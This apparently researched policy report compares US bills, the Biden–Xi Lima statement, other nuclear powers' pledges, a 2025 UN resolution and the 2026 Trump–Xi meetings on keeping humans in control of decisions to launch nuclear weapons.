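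The committee text would prohibit the use of AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The Arms Control Association calls the prohibition categorical and traces the idea to the four sponsors of the 2023 bill. The text would close one gap in that bill, which might have exempted a launcher with a preset target list as a semi-autonomous weapon. Under the committee text, a machine that chose when to fire that launcher would be deciding to initiate a launch. Because the text also covers autonomous technology, a simple electronic trigger might not be exempt just because it was not AI.

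The word "decision" leaves other gaps. If a president ordered a strike and software carried it out in place of the launch crews, a human would still have made the decision to launch, so the new prohibition might not apply. The software would still violate the principle of positive human action in Section 1638. The two provisions would therefore work better together than either would alone.

The text is less clear about AI advice. Read strictly, it might forbid a president from relying on an AI assessment, since that would in a sense be using AI for the decision. The senators probably meant only that a machine must not make the decision itself, because the same provisions urge the Pentagon to use more AI. The text also omits Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, so it is narrower on targeting than the 2023 bill was.

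The committee text prohibits the conduct itself, whereas the 2023 bill prohibited spending on it. Either form would bind the Pentagon. Section 1511 of the committee's bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), does restrict spending. It would bar the Pentagon from using fiscal 2027 money to lower the alert level of its land-based missiles. The committee would thus forbid AI to decide on a launch but keep the missiles ready to launch within minutes, and that readiness makes faster analysis attractive.

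The House took a looser approach to autonomous weapons. Its version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including Directive 3000.09. The new policy would have to keep commanders responsible for the use of force and explain how to identify the people who authorize, supervise and stop it. That provision would not itself prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons. In July, Beyer, one of the 2023 sponsors, backed a separate bipartisan House bill to write human oversight of AI weapons into law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

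The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Stassis, 2026, *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*). On July 14, a motion to move toward debating the Senate's bill had failed, with 50 votes in favor, 46 against and 60 needed (LegiScan, 2026, *US SB4784*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the committee's draft.

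As of December 5, 2026, no compromise text had appeared and the fiscal 2027 act had not become law. The ban is in the committee's draft, but the final act could omit it. In the previous year's negotiations, Congress dropped a Senate deadline for getting the new Sentinel missile into service.

| | 2023 bill | Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Senate committee text, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Spending on the use of an autonomous weapons system, without meaningful human control, to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch | Nothing outright; AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards | Use of AI or autonomous technology for any decision to initiate a nuclear launch or detonation |
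| To whom it applies | Any agency spending federal money | The U.S. government, as a matter of policy | The Defense Department |
| Targeting | Covered, if an autonomous weapons system selects the targets | Not covered | No ban on AI targeting |
| Warning | Not covered | Only in the nonbinding part, which favors AI for securing warning networks | Probably not covered |
| Exceptions | None | None stated | None reported |
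| Does it bind? | It would have, but it never passed | It is law, but has no ban or penalty | Only if enacted; still pending on December 5, 2026 |

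## The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 and what other nuclear powers have said

A ban passed by Congress would bind only the United States. Supporters of the 2023 bill hoped it would also influence other governments, and American diplomats separately obtained a promise from China.

### From the three-power pledge to Lima

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the conference reviewing the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). According to the Arms Control Association, they promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon included similar language in its Nuclear Posture Review two months later.

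Britain had already urged other nuclear states that June to make similar commitments. In September 2024, South Korea hosted a summit on military AI. The summit's outcome document, the "Blueprint for Action," repeated the substance of the 2022 pledge. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not.

President Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. In its readout, a government's own summary of a meeting that the other side does not sign, the White House reported that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." China had never made such a statement, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

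Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was cautious about the agreement's significance. According to the White House transcript of his briefing, he told reporters that "you need to start somewhere" and that a simple principle was a good place to begin. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI. He saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He hoped for more work on preventing mistakes and miscalculation, but said he was not predicting it and that China would have to decide. Asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not."

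A reporter also asked why China had accepted in Lima what it had refused in Seoul. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing. The difference in wording may be part of the reason. The Seoul text covered every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision, whereas the Lima sentence covered only the decision itself, so China could accept it without making any commitment about its early-warning software or planning tools.

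### What the Lima sentence leaves out

The readout does not define "human control" or "decision." As with Section 1638, a government could argue that a leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system in advance had already made the decision. The readout also leaves open whether a president who has three minutes left and approves the only option on a screen is in control in any useful sense.

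The readout does not mention verification. Neither side offered inspections or technical information, and the statement set no date for officials to discuss how to apply it. The closest the readout comes to addressing warning and decision support is a general line about developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner."

The sentence comes in a paragraph about AI but does not itself mention AI, so on its face it would also rule out a crude electronic trigger.

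Supporters of the statement mainly point to how little else the two countries had agreed on. Nuclear talks had stalled over Taiwan, so even one shared sentence about nuclear use was unusual. The Arms Control Association calls such national commitments "meaningful first steps," but says they do not fully address the risks that researchers have since identified.

Skeptics say the promise required little of either country. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that governments have found an AI that launches weapons by itself "relatively easy to disavow" but have still made no formal commitment to renounce one. Sullivan's own remarks partly support the skeptics. If nobody was about to automate a launch, China gave up nothing it was known to want. The verb "maintain"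 also implies that both countries already had human control, so neither had to change anything.

The Biden–Xi statement could be useful even though it required little of either government. A Chinese officer who opposed an automatic launch system could now quote Xi in support, and American negotiators had an agreed sentence to start from. But the statement would help only if people used it, and in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

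Perry World House is more hopeful about what such discussions could achieve. It rejects the common objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last, arguing that armed forces absorb the technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. It also notes that much of AI comes from private companies, whose testing practices are partly public, so diplomats could refer to those practices more easily than to a classified program. Meanwhile, the older route of arms control by treaty is closed for now, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

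### Seven governments, several standards

Russia, India and Pakistan, like China and the three Western powers, have endorsed some form of human control. The Arms Control Association, which collected the statements, sees a "broad but loose consensus." The table shows how much the statements vary.

| Government | Occasion | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Defense AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | The weapons; no stage of the process specified |
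| United States, Britain, France | Joint NPT paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Warning, advice and execution |
| China | Lima meeting, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general |
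| Pakistan | Comments to the UN on military AI | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| India | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, perhaps including ones short of use |
| Russia | National report to the 2026 NPT conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons in general |

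Only the 2022 pledge clearly covers the information that reaches a leader. France cited it again in its report to the 2026 conference, and the Trump administration made a similar promise in its report that May. Britain's separate promise applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems," so British planners evidently wanted to keep the option of using AI. A government could keep the British promise while relying heavily on software for warning, as long as political leaders remained in charge of the weapons.

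China's white paper adds that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility," and it presents human control as a way to prevent unauthorized actions. Responsibility is different from control, because a state can hold a general responsible for a launch that the general had no chance to stop. Unlike the Lima statement, the sentence also doesn't explicitly mention the decision to use nuclear weapons, although nuclear weapons are presumably among the "relevant" systems.

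Russia accepts the principle of human control but objects to most of the terms used to discuss it. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI and said that the human decision-maker is responsible for using force. It opposed including "meaningful human control" in international agreements, as well as language about the "forms and degree of human involvement" and about whether a system is predictable or explainable, arguing that international law does not clearly define any of these terms.

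Russia has a point about the definitions. The sponsors of the 2023 bill had to write their own definition of meaningful human control, and even that did not explain "control." But drafters usually negotiate a definition for a vague term, and Russia's preferred language is no more precise. A "decisive role" for human judgment could describe either an officer who turns a key or a leader who activates Perimeter, the Soviet-built retaliation system, and leaves the rest to machines. Without an agreed standard, Russia can judge its own compliance.

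Pakistan uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which Russia rejects. It "supports" such control over nuclear use and urges all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. In the NPT, that term means only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so read literally, Pakistan was asking those five to make the promise. Its endorsement of the Seoul blueprint is better evidence of what it accepts for itself. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

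### The United Nations vote

On December 1, 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to turn these separate promises into a common demand. Its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) called for "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. This covered the whole system, including the warning networks that the Lima sentence left out. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the subject, and the concern behind it was that false or corrupted data could end up "poisoning" nuclear decision-making and lead to a hasty launch.

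The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, notes that none of the nuclear-weapon states voted for it. Those states include governments that had already promised, in their own statements, the human control that the resolution demanded.

The United States voted no, which Arms Control Today links to the administration's wider outlook on advanced AI. President Trump has since rejected global regulation of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

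That cannot be the whole explanation for the other nuclear powers. According to the United Nations record, the Assembly also adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, so their reservations were probably about the nuclear text in particular. They would have been bothered by its opening, which calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a claim that governments relying on nuclear deterrence tend to resist. They would also have been bothered by its demand for control over entire command systems, which could invite questions about software they already run.

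General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so the defeat had little effect on the nine opponents. RSIS nevertheless sees the resolution as a platform for continued talks on the human role in these systems. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more guarded. It describes the resolution as a cautious move toward reducing risk and attributes its limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. The vote supports that assessment, since the countries able to carry out the demand did not support it.

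### Lieu and Markey ask again

On September 15, 2026, a little over a week before Xi's state visit to Washington, Lieu and Markey sent President Trump a letter. In the letter, quoted in IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026), they wrote that "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself" and asked Trump to get Xi to commit China to "the same principle that the United States already follows." As proof that the United States follows it, they cited Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act, which Lieu's office says they wrote.

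The lawmakers overstated American law when they wrote in their letter that the United States "already requires" that AI not compromise the principle of a human in the loop. Section 1638 is only a statement of policy, so China could have accepted the same language without banning anything.

The lawmakers made this request even though Xi had affirmed human control over nuclear use less than two years earlier. The passages that IANS quotes don't mention the Lima statement or explain why China should make another. There were still good reasons to ask. Xi had made the statement with a president who was about to leave office, the White House had recorded it only in a readout, and no serious talks had followed. The principle in Section 1638 is also broader than the one in the Lima statement, since it covers the execution of an order and the safeguards against an unauthorized one. By asking Trump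 to "get" a commitment from Xi, the lawmakers treated the 2024 statement as less than a commitment, which is also how Perry World House regards such statements.

### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

At their summit of September 24–25, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely except that Trump prefers to call the technology "super intelligence." Neither quoted passage mentions decisions on nuclear use. The White House also reported that the two countries agreed Iran must never have a nuclear weapon, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

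Xi came closest to the lawmakers' request in his opening remarks, when he said that the development of AI should always be "under human control", but he was speaking about AI in general (quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). An account of the leaders' tea the next day by the state news agency Xinhua, in Guangming Online's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), mentions neither AI nor nuclear decisions. Lieu and Markey therefore did not get their commitment in September, at least not in public.

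The incident channel might still help reduce nuclear risk. If an American warning program misclassified a Chinese test as an attack, a quick call could help officers discover the error. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also want to use AI to compete with each other, which makes ambitious joint action very difficult.

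Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." He also said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports no mention of nuclear weapons.

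A nuclear launch is a major military operation by any ordinary reading, so Bessent's rule would cover it. The Shenzhen understanding is much broader in scope than the one from Lima, but it is also looser, because a person can be involved in an operation without controlling it. An officer who watches an automatic launcher and could press a stop button is involved, but only as a human *on* the loop.

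The Chinese account, Xinhua's report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions no agreement on military decisions. In it, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Xinhua may have left the agreement out, or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into something firmer. Neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Lima statement at least appeared in an official readout and named nuclear weapons, while the American version of the Shenzhen agreement comes from a television interview with the treasury secretary.

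The two governments had planned a session of their AI dialogue for November, but neither Xinhua's report nor the Reuters story mentions it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue.
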